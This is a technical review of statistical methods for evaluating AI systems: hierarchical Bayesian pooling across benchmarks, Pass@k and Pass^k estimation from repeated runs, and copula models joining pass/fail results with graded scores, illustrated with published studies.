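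The medians HIP-LLM reports for larger samples cannot be right as printed, because they lie outside the interval that by construction must contain them. The same error appears when the evaluator knows the mix of uses only approximately. Those rows therefore can't support any claim about HIP-LLM's accuracy in large samples.

Even the simulation's "small" samples have at least 100 items per benchmark. In HIP-LLM's standard settings, the prior is worth at most 25 imaginary items on average, so each benchmark's own data carry around 80% of the weight or more. With hundreds of items per domain, an evaluator would report much the same numbers with or without pooling. The simulation does not cover the 12-item test, where the result depends on whether the evaluator pools.

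Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also describe the HiBayES priors as non-informative. That is fair for the prior on the common mean, but not for the prior on the spread, which almost rules out the gap that later appeared in Claude's results.

### Checking a pooled analysis

A prior predictive check could have revealed that mismatch before anyone fitted the model. In this check, which Luettgau and colleagues recommend, the analyst draws parameters from the prior and simulates scores from them. With the HiBayES priors, half of the simulated pairs of benchmarks differ by only about a point, and at least 99 in 100 differ by less than 13 points. An analyst who knows that reading tests are easier for language models than data-science problems would widen the prior.

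After fitting the model, the analyst first has to confirm that the sampling algorithm has converged. HiBayES runs four independent chains and compares them. Agreement between the chains shows that the sampler has found the model's posterior, but not that the model fits the data.

A posterior predictive check tests whether a model could plausibly have produced the real results. It draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a dataset of the same size from each draw, and compares the simulations with the real data. The comparison should use something the model could get wrong, such as how the correct answers split between the two coding sets. Comparing the total number of correct coding answers would be pointless, because the coding parameter is fitted to match it. HiBayES includes this kind of check in its workflow but not in its examples, though its figures allow a rough version. The merged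 model, which uses one parameter for both coding sets, gives every coding question the same 47% chance of a correct answer, so it predicts a score between about 43% and 51% on the 1,000 DS-1000 problems. In the paper's comparison of two language models, Claude's interval on those problems is 34% to 40%, below the predicted range.

The merged model fails this check. If Claude solved about 37% of the DS-1000 problems and 47% of all coding questions, it must have solved more than 80% of the 257 Python exercises. Its coding score is 47% because DS-1000 is about four times as large as the Python set. If the two sets had equal weight, the score would be nearer 60%. The narrow interval from 44% to 49% applies to this mixture of questions. Adding a level for the separate benchmarks would fix the problem, and Luettgau and colleagues include one when they compare two language models.

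Formal model comparison estimates which of several models would best predict new data. HiBayES does this with the WAIC, a score that combines fit to the data with a penalty for flexibility. Its best use of the WAIC is on 11,650 runs by four language models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, an agent either passed every time or failed every time. A plain binomial model with one success rate per condition fits this pattern badly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task, had the better WAIC.

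The WAIC is much less useful for choosing the prior on $\tau$. Pooled and unpooled models make nearly identical predictions for further questions from a large benchmark. Their predictions differ for the 12-item test, but 12 items are too few to show which is right.

Checking that choice requires refitting the model under other priors, as in the table for the 12-item test, which uses four values of $\tau$. The range should include values that interested parties would propose. For example, a firm that wants to release the system might argue for 8 points and a regulator for 20. If those values lead to different decisions, the evaluation has not settled which one to make.

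Last, the report to the firm should print raw and pooled scores side by side, as HiBayES already does in its plots. The entry for the small safety test could read "5 of 12 passed (42%); pooled estimate 62%, with 27% of the weight on the test's own items." Readers can then see that the other tests raised the estimate by 20 points, and ask which tests were responsible.

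## Repeated runs of one system: several metrics from one distribution

Four benchmarks are too few to estimate well how widely a system's true scores are spread. A single benchmark has tens or thousands of items, so a model that pools the items within one benchmark has much more data. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit such a model to a fixed system's results from a few attempts at each item. They use that one fit to calculate several metrics, including some defined over far more runs than the system has made.

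Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at an item succeeds, and Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over items. At k = 1 both equal the ordinary pass rate. AUC@k is the average of Pass@1 through Pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) interprets Pass@k as whether retries can rescue the task and Pass^k as whether success is consistently reproducible. The firm cares about Pass@5 if someone checks the office agent's work and can make it try again, and about Pass^5 if the agent does the same job every weekday and nobody checks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also applies Pass@k to harmful successes, predicting how often an attacker with many attempts will get a model to break its safety rules.

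### Fitting the distribution

Each item $j$ has its own success probability $\theta_j$ for this system. With $y_j$ successes in $m_j$ runs, the model is

$$
y_j \mid \theta_j \sim \text{Binomial}(m_j, \theta_j), \qquad \theta_j \sim \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\, \text{Beta}(\alpha_h, \beta_h).
$$

The second part is a mixture of beta distributions with weights $w_h$ that add up to one. A single beta distribution can take many shapes, including a U, where most items have a success probability near zero or one. A mixture can add more peaks, such as a peak for a separate cluster of medium-hard items.

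Nobody observes $\theta_j$, so the likelihood of a count has to average over all its possible values. For a beta mixture that average has an exact formula,

$$
P(y_j) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h \binom{m_j}{y_j} \frac{\alpha_h^{(y_j)}\, \beta_h^{(m_j-y_j)}}{(\alpha_h+\beta_h)^{(m_j)}},
$$

where $x^{(n)}$ stands for the product $x(x+1)\cdots(x+n-1)$, and $x^{(0)}$ is 1. The software multiplies these probabilities over all items and searches for the weights and shapes that make the product largest, which is marginal maximum likelihood. It does this for one to four components and picks the number with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters.

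Despite that name, this is empirical Bayes, not a full Bayesian analysis. The mixture acts as a prior for the items, but Tironi and colleagues estimate it from the data and get one best set of parameters, with no posterior around it. HiBayES, by contrast, puts priors on the common mean and the spread. Because Tironi and colleagues have no posterior for the parameters, their 95% intervals are confidence intervals. They calculate these with the delta method, which combines the estimated uncertainty in the parameters with how much a small change in them would change each metric. The method treats the chosen number of components as known.

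### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose the fit is a single Beta(2,1), whose mean is 2/3. The first run at a random item succeeds with probability 2/3. If it does, the item is probably one of the easier ones, so the second run succeeds with probability 3/4, the third with 4/5, and so on:

$$
\text{Pass}^5 = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{6}{7} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.286.
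$$

Failures accumulate in the same way, so the probability of five in a row is $\frac13\cdot\frac24\cdot\frac35\cdot\frac46\cdot\frac57 = \frac{1}{21}$ and Pass@5 is 0.952. Giving every item the mean success probability of 2/3 would yield 0.132 for the probability that all five runs succeed and 0.996 for Pass@5, which greatly understates the system's consistency and slightly overstates its chance of success with retries. The table includes two other distributions for comparison.

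| Success probabilities of the items | Pass rate | Pass^5 | Pass@5 | AUC@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.132 | 0.996 | 0.900 |
| Beta(4,2), narrower | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.976 | 0.878 |
| Beta(2,1) | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.952 | 0.857 |
| Beta(3,1), higher mean | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.982 | 0.911 |

Each row determines every metric, so the correlations between them don't have to be estimated separately. The item-level correlation between Pass^5 and Pass@5, for example, follows from the distribution and is 0.40 for Beta(2,1). It is not higher, even though both quantities rise with $\theta$, because they rise over different ranges of $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.5$, Pass@5 has already reached 0.97 while Pass^5 is still at 0.03.

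The errors of the two estimates are also correlated, either positively or negatively. A fit that puts the mean too high overstates both metrics, as the last two rows show. A fit with the right mean but too much spread overstates Pass^5 and understates Pass@5. The covariance matrix of the fitted parameters determines which effect dominates. The delta method already uses this matrix, so estimating the joint uncertainty requires no extra modelling or runs.

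This avoids the problem of the missing system-level correlation. The evaluator estimates all the metrics from the same counts and so never uses the value of one to guess another.

### From five runs to sixty

Pass^k can be estimated without a model when each item has at least k runs. If an item passed 4 of 5 runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of Pass^2 is 0.6. Averaged over items, this combinatorial estimate is unbiased, but it is undefined when k exceeds the number of runs.

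Plugging each item's observed success rate into the formula, the obvious substitute, gives very inaccurate estimates at long horizons. An item with a true success probability of 5% fails all five runs 77% of the time. The plug-in estimate of its Pass@60 is then zero, though the true value is 95%. An item with a true probability of 80% passes all five runs a third of the time, which gives it an estimated Pass^60 of 1, though the true value is about one in 650,000.

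Tironi and colleagues compared their fit with this plug-in method on 104 groups, each consisting of one model on one benchmark, with 80 recorded runs per item. Eighty groups (Trace) are 20 open models on four mathematics competitions of 30 problems each. Another 20 (Math) are four model configurations on five newer competitions, and the last four (GPQA) are the same configurations on 3,600 graduate-level questions. The researchers drew five runs per item, estimated the metrics at k = 60, and measured the distance from the direct estimate based on all 80 runs. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points:

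| Dataset | Pass@60, plug-in | Pass@60, mixture | Pass^60, plug-in | Pass^60, mixture | AUC@60, plug-in | AUC@60, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Math | 8.8 | 3.8 | 23.4 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| GPQA | 17.9 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 12.8 | 1.1 |

The mixture cuts the error by roughly half or more in every case. The median group needed 15 runs per item with the mixture, and 35 with the plug-in method, to get within 3 points of the reference, averaged over Pass^60 and AUC@60. GPQA has the smallest errors, probably in large part because a distribution can be estimated much more precisely from 3,600 items than from 30, though its questions and models also differ.

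BIC chose a single beta distribution over a mixture in 95% of all fits, including every GPQA fit at five runs. Kazdan and colleagues had already fitted a single beta to raw counts for Pass@k. The results are good evidence that fitting a distribution works better than plugging in raw rates, but they hardly test whether extra mixture components help.

When the number of runs is at least the target horizon k, the direct estimator is more accurate than the mixture. Across all such settings, its average error for Pass^k on Trace was 1.0 points against 1.9 for the mixture, and its error was lower on every dataset and metric. The comparison somewhat favours the direct estimator, since the reference is the same estimator applied to a larger set that includes the same runs. (With all 80 runs its error is zero by construction.) Even so, there is little reason to accept a model's assumptions when the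 metric can be estimated directly from the data, and Tironi and colleagues recommend the direct estimator in that case.

On one competition, AIME 2025, all 60 intervals (20 models, three metrics) contained the 80-run reference, but this is weaker evidence for the intervals than it looks. They were 25 to 30 points wide on average, and they are for the wider population of problems, whereas the reference covers only the same 30. An interval built to contain the population value should nearly always contain the value for those 30 problems. Showing that 95% intervals contain the population value 95% of the time would take a simulation with a known distribution, or many fresh sets of problems.

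### A separate prior for every item

A fully Bayesian treatment of repeated runs can do without the shared distribution. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) gives every item its own Dirichlet prior. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to any number of outcome categories, such as correct, partly correct and refused. With the uniform prior, the posterior for an item adds one imaginary run in each category to the real ones. A metric is a set of weights on the categories, and its posterior mean and variance have exact formulas. Two metrics with different weights are again correlated, since both come from the same category probabilities.

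With a uniform prior and equal numbers of runs, this method ranks systems in the same order as their average scores, but its estimates can be far off when runs are few. If a system fails all 150 attempts, five on each of 30 items, every item's posterior mean is 1/7, so the estimated pass rate is 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 19%. This happens because the 30 priors, though individually vague, together imply an average pass rate of 50% with a standard deviation of only 5 points before any data. A fitted beta distribution would put nearly all the items near zero.

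Hariri and colleagues also report that their method reaches a stable ranking of models in fewer runs than Pass@k, about 27 instead of 49 on one competition. However, their reference ranking uses the average score over 80 runs, and Pass@8 measures something else, so it may have good reason to rank models differently. Their simulation with priors taken from an older version of the model is more useful for a single system. One or two old runs per item improved the early rankings of the new versions, while 16 eventually made them worse than they were with no old data.

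*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses independent beta priors, and calculates three metrics from the same posteriors: the mean success probability across items, the lowest success probability, and the number of items whose success probability exceeds a threshold. On 27 web-search questions from the GAIA benchmark, a single run passed 17, but the most probable number of questions with a success rate above 90% was six. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the model refused most prompts almost every time. But with probability 0.9, the lowest refusal rate was below 2%, meaning that the model would nearly always answer at least one of the requests.

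Because the posterior updates after every run, the evaluator can choose the next item according to where another run should help most. An item contributes variance $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ to the threshold count, where $\gamma$ is the posterior probability that the item lies below the threshold, so runs go to items whose status is in doubt. On the two agent benchmarks, this saved 43% to 44% of the runs on average compared with cycling through all items. On JailbreakBench at a threshold of 95%, it saved nothing because nearly all the prompts were alike. These savings are based on how quickly the estimate approaches the one the same model would give with all the stored runs. When Kher and colleagues instead used raw success rates as the reference, the accuracy advantage at ten runs per item mostly disappeared on the agent benchmarks, although those rates are themselves noisy with 20 stored runs per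 item.

A sequence of runs chosen to estimate one metric can be poorly suited to another. Estimating the threshold count requires runs on items near the threshold. For Pass@k, Kazdan and colleagues derive an ideal allocation that gives the most runs to items with a success probability of $1/(2k)$, which is below 1% for k = 60.

With separate priors, each item's estimate also uses only that item's few runs. On JailbreakBench, after five runs per prompt, switching between five standard priors still changed the average error of the threshold count by at least 60 prompts out of 100. Partial pooling across items, which Kher and colleagues mention as future work, would have helped here because each prompt's estimate would also have used the other 99 prompts, where near-certain refusal is normal.

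### When the fit misleads

The formulas for Pass@k and Pass^k assume that an item's runs are independent given its success probability. Suppose an agent misreads a task in half of all sessions, and its reading determines whether every attempt in that session succeeds. Each run succeeds half the time, so the model gives a Pass@5 of 97% and a Pass^5 of 3%, but for five attempts in one session both are 50%. An agent that learns from its failed attempts also violates the assumption, and its retries do better than the model predicts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude self-reflection, code repair guided by error messages, and attacks that adapt to earlier refusals, although people often use repeated attempts in these ways.

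Metrics over many attempts depend on the ends of the distribution of $\theta$, and a few runs provide little information about those. Counts from five runs carry information only about the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^5$, whereas Pass^60 is the average of $\theta^{60}$, so its estimate depends on the assumed beta shape. For example, $\theta$ could follow Beta(2,1) across all items, or 3% of the items could be impossible for the system and the rest follow Beta(2,1). In a test of 30 items with five runs each, the expected number of items with no success is 1.4 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, a difference too small to detect. After 60 attempts, the share of unsolved items is 0.05% in the first case and 3% in the second. The delta-method interval doesn't account for this risk because it assumes the fitted family of distributions is correct.

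Choosing items adaptively can worsen the errors caused by assuming the wrong shape for the score distribution. In a simulation by Kher and colleagues, an AI judge gave some answers very high marks on some runs and very low marks on others. As the runs concentrated on those answers, a model that allowed only one peak per item produced wrong estimates with high certainty, and its 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13% to 23% of repetitions.

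Finally, the single distribution covers only metrics that are functions of one success probability. A low Pass^5 means that the office agent often fails at least once in five days, but a failure could be an unfinished spreadsheet or a deleted folder. Milletarì and Kundu caution that success-based metrics help evaluate the severity of failures but do not replace that evaluation. Harm and refusal have their own probabilities on each item, and pass/fail results alone, however many there are, cannot determine how those probabilities vary with $\theta$.

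## A pass/fail result and a graded score for the same run

A grader gives each of the office agent's 1,000 runs a quality mark from 0 to 10, which the pass/fail results cannot determine. A joint model of the two metrics has to combine a binary result with a graded score, and no standard distribution covers such a pair. A copula avoids this problem by keeping each metric's own distribution and adding a separate function for the dependence between them.

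### Sklar's theorem

Let $Y_1$ be 1 if a run passes and 0 if it fails, and let $Y_2$ be its quality mark. Write $F_2(y)$ for the probability of a mark of $y$ or lower, and $F_1$ for the same function of the pass result. These two functions describe the marginal distributions. Abe Sklar showed in 1959 that every joint distribution $F$ has a copula $C$ with

$$F(y_1, y_2) = C\big(F_1(y_1),\, F_2(y_2)\big).$$

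In words, the probability that both outcomes fall at or below given values depends only on each value's percentile in its own distribution. For example, $F_2$ turns a mark of 7.5 into a percentile, say the 84th, which the copula takes as input. Conversely, any copula combined with any two marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution with those marginals. An analyst can therefore choose a suitable distribution for each metric first and model the dependence afterwards.

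Independence is the copula $C(u,v) = uv$. The most common alternative is the Gaussian copula,

$$C(u,v) = \Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(u),\, \Phi^{-1}(v);\, \rho\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\Phi_2$ is its two-dimensional version with correlation $\rho$. It is easiest to think of each run as having two hidden normal scores, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, with correlation $\rho$. The run passes if $Z_1$ is above a threshold, and the percentile of $Z_2$ becomes the percentile of the mark. The evaluator never sees $Z_1$, so $\rho$ is a latent correlation.

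### The likelihood of one run

With a pass rate of $p$, the threshold for $Z_1$ has to be $-\Phi^{-1}(p)$, because a standard normal variable exceeds that value with probability $p$. A mark of $y_2$ reveals the other hidden score exactly, as $z = \Phi^{-1}(F_2(y_2))$. Given $z$, the score $Z_1$ is normal with mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The probability of a pass given the mark is therefore

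$$\pi(y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) + \rho z}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

and the likelihood of the run is the density of its mark times the probability of its pass result given that mark:

$$L = f_2(y_2)\; \pi(y_2)^{\,y_1}\, \big(1-\pi(y_2)\big)^{1-y_1}.$$

Here $f_2$ is the density of the marks. Hagemann, Marra and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for similarity of multivariate mixed outcomes using generalised joint regression models*, give the same expression for any copula. They differentiate $C$ with respect to its second argument to get the probability of a failure, which is $1-\pi(y_2)$ for the Gaussian copula.

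Suppose a version of the agent passes 80% of its runs, its marks are normally distributed with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, and the latent correlation is 0.6. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is 0.84, a run with a mark of 4.5, one standard deviation below the mean, has a pass probability of $\Phi(0.24/0.8)$, or 0.62.

| Quality mark | Standard deviations from the mean | Probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|
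| 3.0 | −2 | 0.33 |
| 4.5 | −1 | 0.62 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 7.5 | +1 | 0.96 |
| 9.0 | +2 | 0.99 |

The ordinary correlation between the pass/fail results and the marks is lower than the latent correlation of 0.6. It equals $\rho\,\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, which gives 0.42 at a pass rate of 80%, 0.48 at 50% and 0.28 at 95%. Even a latent correlation of 1 would give only 0.70 at a pass rate of 80%, because zeros and ones cannot closely track normally distributed marks. Two agents with different pass rates can therefore have different ordinary correlations even if the link between passing and quality is equally strong in both.

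Neither marginal distribution depends on $\rho$. Adding the likelihoods of a pass and a fail at any mark gives $f_2$, and averaging $\pi(y_2)$ over all marks gives 0.80. The evaluator can therefore report that the agent passes 80% of its runs and averages 6 out of 10, and both figures mean the same as in separate analyses. Some other joint models lack this property. Alt, Psioda and Ibrahim, in *A Bayesian approach to multiple testing, analysis, and study design*, cite a warning that models with a shared random effect can be difficult or impossible to compare with separate models.

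The correlation $\rho$ changes the probability of combinations of outcomes. Under the model, 15.6% of runs both pass and earn more than 7.5, compared with 12.7% if the two outcomes were independent. These figures assume that the marks are normally distributed. If half the marks cluster around 3 and half around 9, the percentiles from a normal curve will be wrong, and so will the estimate of $\rho$. The analyst should check each marginal distribution before checking the dependence.

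### Priors

The model has four unknowns: the pass rate, the mean and standard deviation of the marks, and $\rho$. Vague priors need care. Alt and colleagues point out that a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 on the logit of a pass rate puts most of its probability on rates close to 0 or 1, even though it looks uninformative. About 65% of the probability is on pass rates below 1% or above 99%.

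Their default prior for a pass rate is a guess of 50% with a weight $\lambda$, for which they suggest 0.10. This prior is stronger than it looks, because it is equivalent to adding $\lambda n$ imaginary runs, half of them passes, to the $n$ real ones. With 1,000 real runs, it adds 100 imaginary ones and lowers the estimate from an observed 80% to 77%. A weight of 0.002 would add just two, which is the same as treating every pass rate as equally plausible before seeing the results.

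For the correlations they use the LKJ prior, which gives a correlation matrix $\Gamma$ a density proportional to $|\Gamma|^{\eta-1}$. With two metrics the determinant $|\Gamma|$ is $1-\rho^2$, so $\eta = 1$ makes all values of $\rho$ equally likely and a larger $\eta$ favours values near zero. With more metrics, $\eta = 1$ is still uniform over correlation matrices but not over each single correlation, because most matrices with extreme entries are not valid correlation matrices. With ten metrics and $\eta = 1$, 95% of the prior for any one correlation lies between −0.58 and 0.58. An evaluator with ten metrics who expects two of them to correlate at 0.8 would need a different prior.

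With one pass/fail metric and one graded one, the likelihood above is easy to compute. Each further pass/fail metric doubles the number of terms in each run's likelihood, and Alt and colleagues avoid summing them by treating the hidden scores as unknowns. The software repeatedly draws a hidden score for every pass/fail result, on the side of the threshold that matches that result, and then updates the other parameters as if it had observed the scores. The same method handles whole-number marks, since a mark of 7 restricts the hidden score to an interval.

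### Tasks with their own difficulty

So far the model treats the 1,000 runs as unrelated, although the agent attempted each of the 200 tasks five times. A hierarchical version adds two effects for each task $j$, one for passing and one for quality:

$$
Y_{1jr} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ a + u_{1j} + e_{1jr} > 0, \qquad Y_{2jr} = m + u_{2j} + e_{2jr}.
$$

The item-level correlation is between the task effects $u_{1j}$ and $u_{2j}$, and the run-level correlation is between the effects $e_{1jr}$ and $e_{2jr}$ of run $r$. All four effects are normally distributed. The standard deviation of $e_{1jr}$ is fixed at 1 because a pass/fail result has no scale of its own, and the other three standard deviations get priors.

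The simpler model's single correlation blends these two. If tasks and runs each account for half the variance of both hidden scores, the blend is a plain average, so 0.6 could come from an item-level correlation of 0.9 and a run-level correlation of 0.3. The difference matters to a firm that lets the agent try one task five times and keeps the attempt with the best mark. On a task of typical difficulty, the agent passes 88% of the time. The overall rate is only 80% because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. An attempt whose mark is one standard deviation above that task's usual mark passes 94% of the time, and one equally far below passes 82% of the time. The range in the table above, 0.62 to 0.96, greatly overstates the benefit of picking the best attempt, because most of it reflects the difference between easy and hard tasks.

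Ignoring the tasks would also understate the standard error of the pass rate, at 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

Sometimes two metrics share items but not runs, as when a script checks one set of attempts and an expert rates another. There is then no pair of outcomes from one run to join, and the copula belongs one level up, on each item's underlying rates. Nikoloulopoulos (2015), in *A mixed effect model for bivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies*, builds this version for the two accuracy rates of a medical test, which come from separate groups of people. In the notation of repeated runs,

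$$
y_{1j} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{1j}, \theta_{1j}), \quad y_{2j} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{2j}, \theta_{2j}), \quad \big(F_1(\theta_{1j}),\, F_2(\theta_{2j})\big) \sim C.
$$

The marginals $F_1$ and $F_2$ can be beta distributions like those fitted to repeated runs of one metric, which extends the single-metric model to a second metric with its own probabilities. Nikoloulopoulos objects to an earlier proposal that applied the copula directly to the observed counts. A count out of 5 and a count out of 20 have different possible values, so no single copula can describe both, and the earlier proposal works only if the numbers of observations are the same in every study.

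### Uses in medicine and in AI testing

Drug trials raise a problem similar to the agent's, because a doctor wants to know both whether a treatment works and how toxic it is. Hagemann and colleagues use the Gaussian copula to test whether two groups of patients respond alike over a range of doses. For each outcome, they fit a dose-response curve to each group and find the largest gap between the two curves. If the larger of the two gaps is below a threshold, they call the groups similar. They set that threshold by simulating many trials from the fitted model, using the copula to give the simulated patients realistically correlated outcomes. Testing each outcome separately would also be valid, but it too often fails to detect similarity, especially in small trials.

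The same procedure could compare two versions of an agent over tasks of increasing length. Unlike the underlying model, it requires a single limit for both outcomes, so a continuous toxicity measure must be rescaled until, say, 0.15 on its scale matters as much as 15 percentage points of efficacy.

*Generalized Engression Models* (Shen, Guo and Bach, 2026) tests how well the Gaussian copula describes real mixed data, using a health survey of 27,983 people. The survey data included seven continuous measurements for each person, five yes/no indicators of diagnoses and medication, and a rating of their own health. One quantity of interest was undiagnosed disease, meaning a laboratory value above the diagnostic threshold in someone without a diagnosis. This event combines a continuous measurement with a yes/no indicator. The paper's own method trains a neural network to turn a person's characteristics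 and random noise into hidden scores, which fixed rules convert into outcomes. Training rewards simulated outcomes that are close to the real ones but still vary among themselves.

The network predicted the joint distribution better than the Gaussian copula did on every random split of the data. It also predicted the individual continuous and yes/no outcomes better on almost every split, so the copula model got those distributions wrong as well as the dependence between them. This is a weakness of the copula when data are plentiful. But the comparison comes from the inventors of the network method and uses a survey of 28,000 people, far more data than an evaluator with 200 tasks has. The copula also summarises the dependence between two metrics in one number with a posterior distribution, whereas the network produces draws of outcomes and gives no posterior for a pass rate.

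No published study seems to have fitted a model of this kind to a single AI system's pass/fail results and graded scores. The closest study, *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has two yes/no outcomes. The researchers fitted a Gaussian copula to each of 16 language models separately, to measure whether a model refuses the factual questions it would get wrong. In the first pass, the model could refuse. In the second, it had to answer every question it had refused, so each question had both a refusal result and a right or wrong answer. The researchers then chose the latent correlation that best fitted the four counts (refused or not, wrong or not) and converted it to a rank correlation, which they call the Refusal Index.

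Because the copula separates dependence from marginals, the index should not change when a prompt only makes the model more cautious. It was mostly stable across four prompts and five models, with an average coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.09, compared with 0.39 for the refusal rate and 0.22 for a commonly used F-score. The index varied much more for one model, Gemma 3 12B, with a coefficient of 0.23.

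Pan and colleagues define the index as an item-level correlation, between each question's probability of refusal and its probability of error, but they estimate it from single runs. If some refusals and some errors are due to independent luck, the observed outcomes are less correlated than the probabilities, and the estimate is too low. In the hierarchical model above, with half of each variance due to independent luck, a true item-level correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. Repeated runs of each question would separate item-level from run-level variation.

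### Passing every check

Firms often care about a joint event over many metrics, such as a run passing all five of these checks: the file opens, the figures are right, and the agent leaked nothing, deleted nothing and stayed within budget. Even if each check passes 95% of the time, the firm still needs to know how often a run passes all five.

The five rates leave a wide range open. If no two checks ever fail on the same run, the failures add up to 25% and the run passes everything 75% of the time. If the checks always fail together, the answer is 95%. In general, the probability that all checks pass lies between

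$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_k (1-p_k)\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_k\, p_k .$$

If five checks each pass 95% of runs and are independent, $0.95^5$, or 77%, of runs pass all five, which is close to the lowest possible rate of 75%. A Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.6 between every two checks gives 85%. With that correlation, assuming independence would underestimate the rate by 8 points, far more than the sampling error in any of the five individual pass rates after a thousand runs. A model is necessary only when different checks cover different runs, and it then needs either some runs scored on more than one check or an assumption about the correlation. If one judge scores all five checks, part of the correlation may come from the judge's errors.

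The same pairwise correlations can be consistent with different shares of runs passing every check. With a latent correlation of 0.6, any two of the checks fail together on about 1.6% of runs. That figure would be the same if all five failed together on 1.6% of runs and every other failure occurred alone, but then only 81% of runs would pass every check. The Gaussian copula gives 85% because it assumes that the pairwise correlations determine how often three or more checks fail together.

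That assumption held up well in one test on language models. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) gave 12 models 8,366 yes/no medical questions and fitted the correlation of each pair from how often both were wrong on the same question. The fitted copula also closely reproduced how often three, six or nine models were wrong together, which the fit did not guarantee. However, these are correlations between systems answering the same question, not between metrics of one system. The researchers fitted and checked the copula on the same data, and even the best model was wrong on about 17% of the questions, so the result provides little evidence about rare failures.

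A benchmark can also score the joint event directly. NESSiE, by Bertram and Geiping (2026), tests whether a language model follows very simple rules about information, such as giving a keyword only to someone with authorisation. Each of its 41 test cases gives the model at least two different user messages under the same instructions. The model should help with one and withhold the information from another. A case counts as solved under the "Safe & Helpful" metric only if the model gets both kinds right, so a model can't score well by always answering or always refusing. The two answers come from separate runs, so only item-level correlation, not run-level correlation, affects how the two failure rates combine.

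| Model | Helpful | Safe | Lowest possible joint score | Joint score if independent | Reported joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.6% | 86.0% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 99.7% | 62.7% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.9% | 31.1% | 22.0% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87.5% | 22.8% | 10.3% | 20.0% | 17.7% |

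Five of the 16 models were always helpful, which leaves only one possible value for the joint score. Of the other eleven, eight had a joint score exactly at the lower bound, so none of their attempts both said too much and said too little. This is weaker evidence of strong negative dependence than it seems. With 369 attempts per model, independent failures would have coincided in about eight attempts across these eight models. But each model attempted the same 41 cases nine times and probably failed many of them repeatedly. If a model's attempts at a case always turned out alike, independence would predict only about one case where the failures coincide.

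*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, cites NESSiE as evidence that a model can look strong on safety and on helpfulness separately and still be weak on the two together. With two metrics this gap is limited, because a model that scores 95% on each must score at least 90% jointly. The low joint scores in NESSiE come almost entirely from low safety scores. Qwen3 VL 32B, for example, was safe 62.7% of the time and both safe and helpful 62.4% of the time. Bertram and Geiping likewise found that placing an unrelated conversation before the test message lowered the joint score by at least 15% but left helpfulness intact. The separate rates need to be reported with the joint score, which doesn't show whether safety or helpfulness failed.

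### What pass/fail data cannot reveal about a copula

Sklar's theorem gives exactly one copula when both metrics are continuous, but not when either is discrete, a problem Christian Genest and Johanna Nešlehová discussed at length in 2007. The data determine the copula only at percentiles that the marginal distributions reach. A pass/fail metric with a 20% failure rate reaches only one percentile between 0 and 100, the 20th.

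Suppose metric A fails on 20% of runs, metric B on 10%, and both on 6%. These three numbers are everything that the data on two yes/no metrics contain, and all they determine about the copula is one value, $C(0.2, 0.1) = 0.06$. A Gaussian copula with $\rho = 0.6$ passes through that point. So does the Clayton copula,

$$C(u,v) = \big(u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1\big)^{-1/\theta},$$

with $\theta = 0.68$. Both fit perfectly, and no number of further runs will favour one over the other.

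The choice of copula doesn't change the 6% or the probability of any other combination of these passes and failures. It matters when someone uses the fitted model to answer a question the data don't cover. Suppose both metrics are based on hidden degrees of failure, and the firm wants to know what share of all runs are among the worst 1% on both A and B. The Gaussian copula gives 0.19% and the Clayton copula gives 0.37%. The data don't support either figure without the assumed formula.

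Nikoloulopoulos argues that some statisticians have overstated the problem. He says Genest and Nešlehová warn only against estimating such copulas from ranks, and recommend maximum likelihood instead, which can handle discrete data. This argument supports the estimate of $\rho$ if the copula is Gaussian, but doesn't provide a way to test whether it is.

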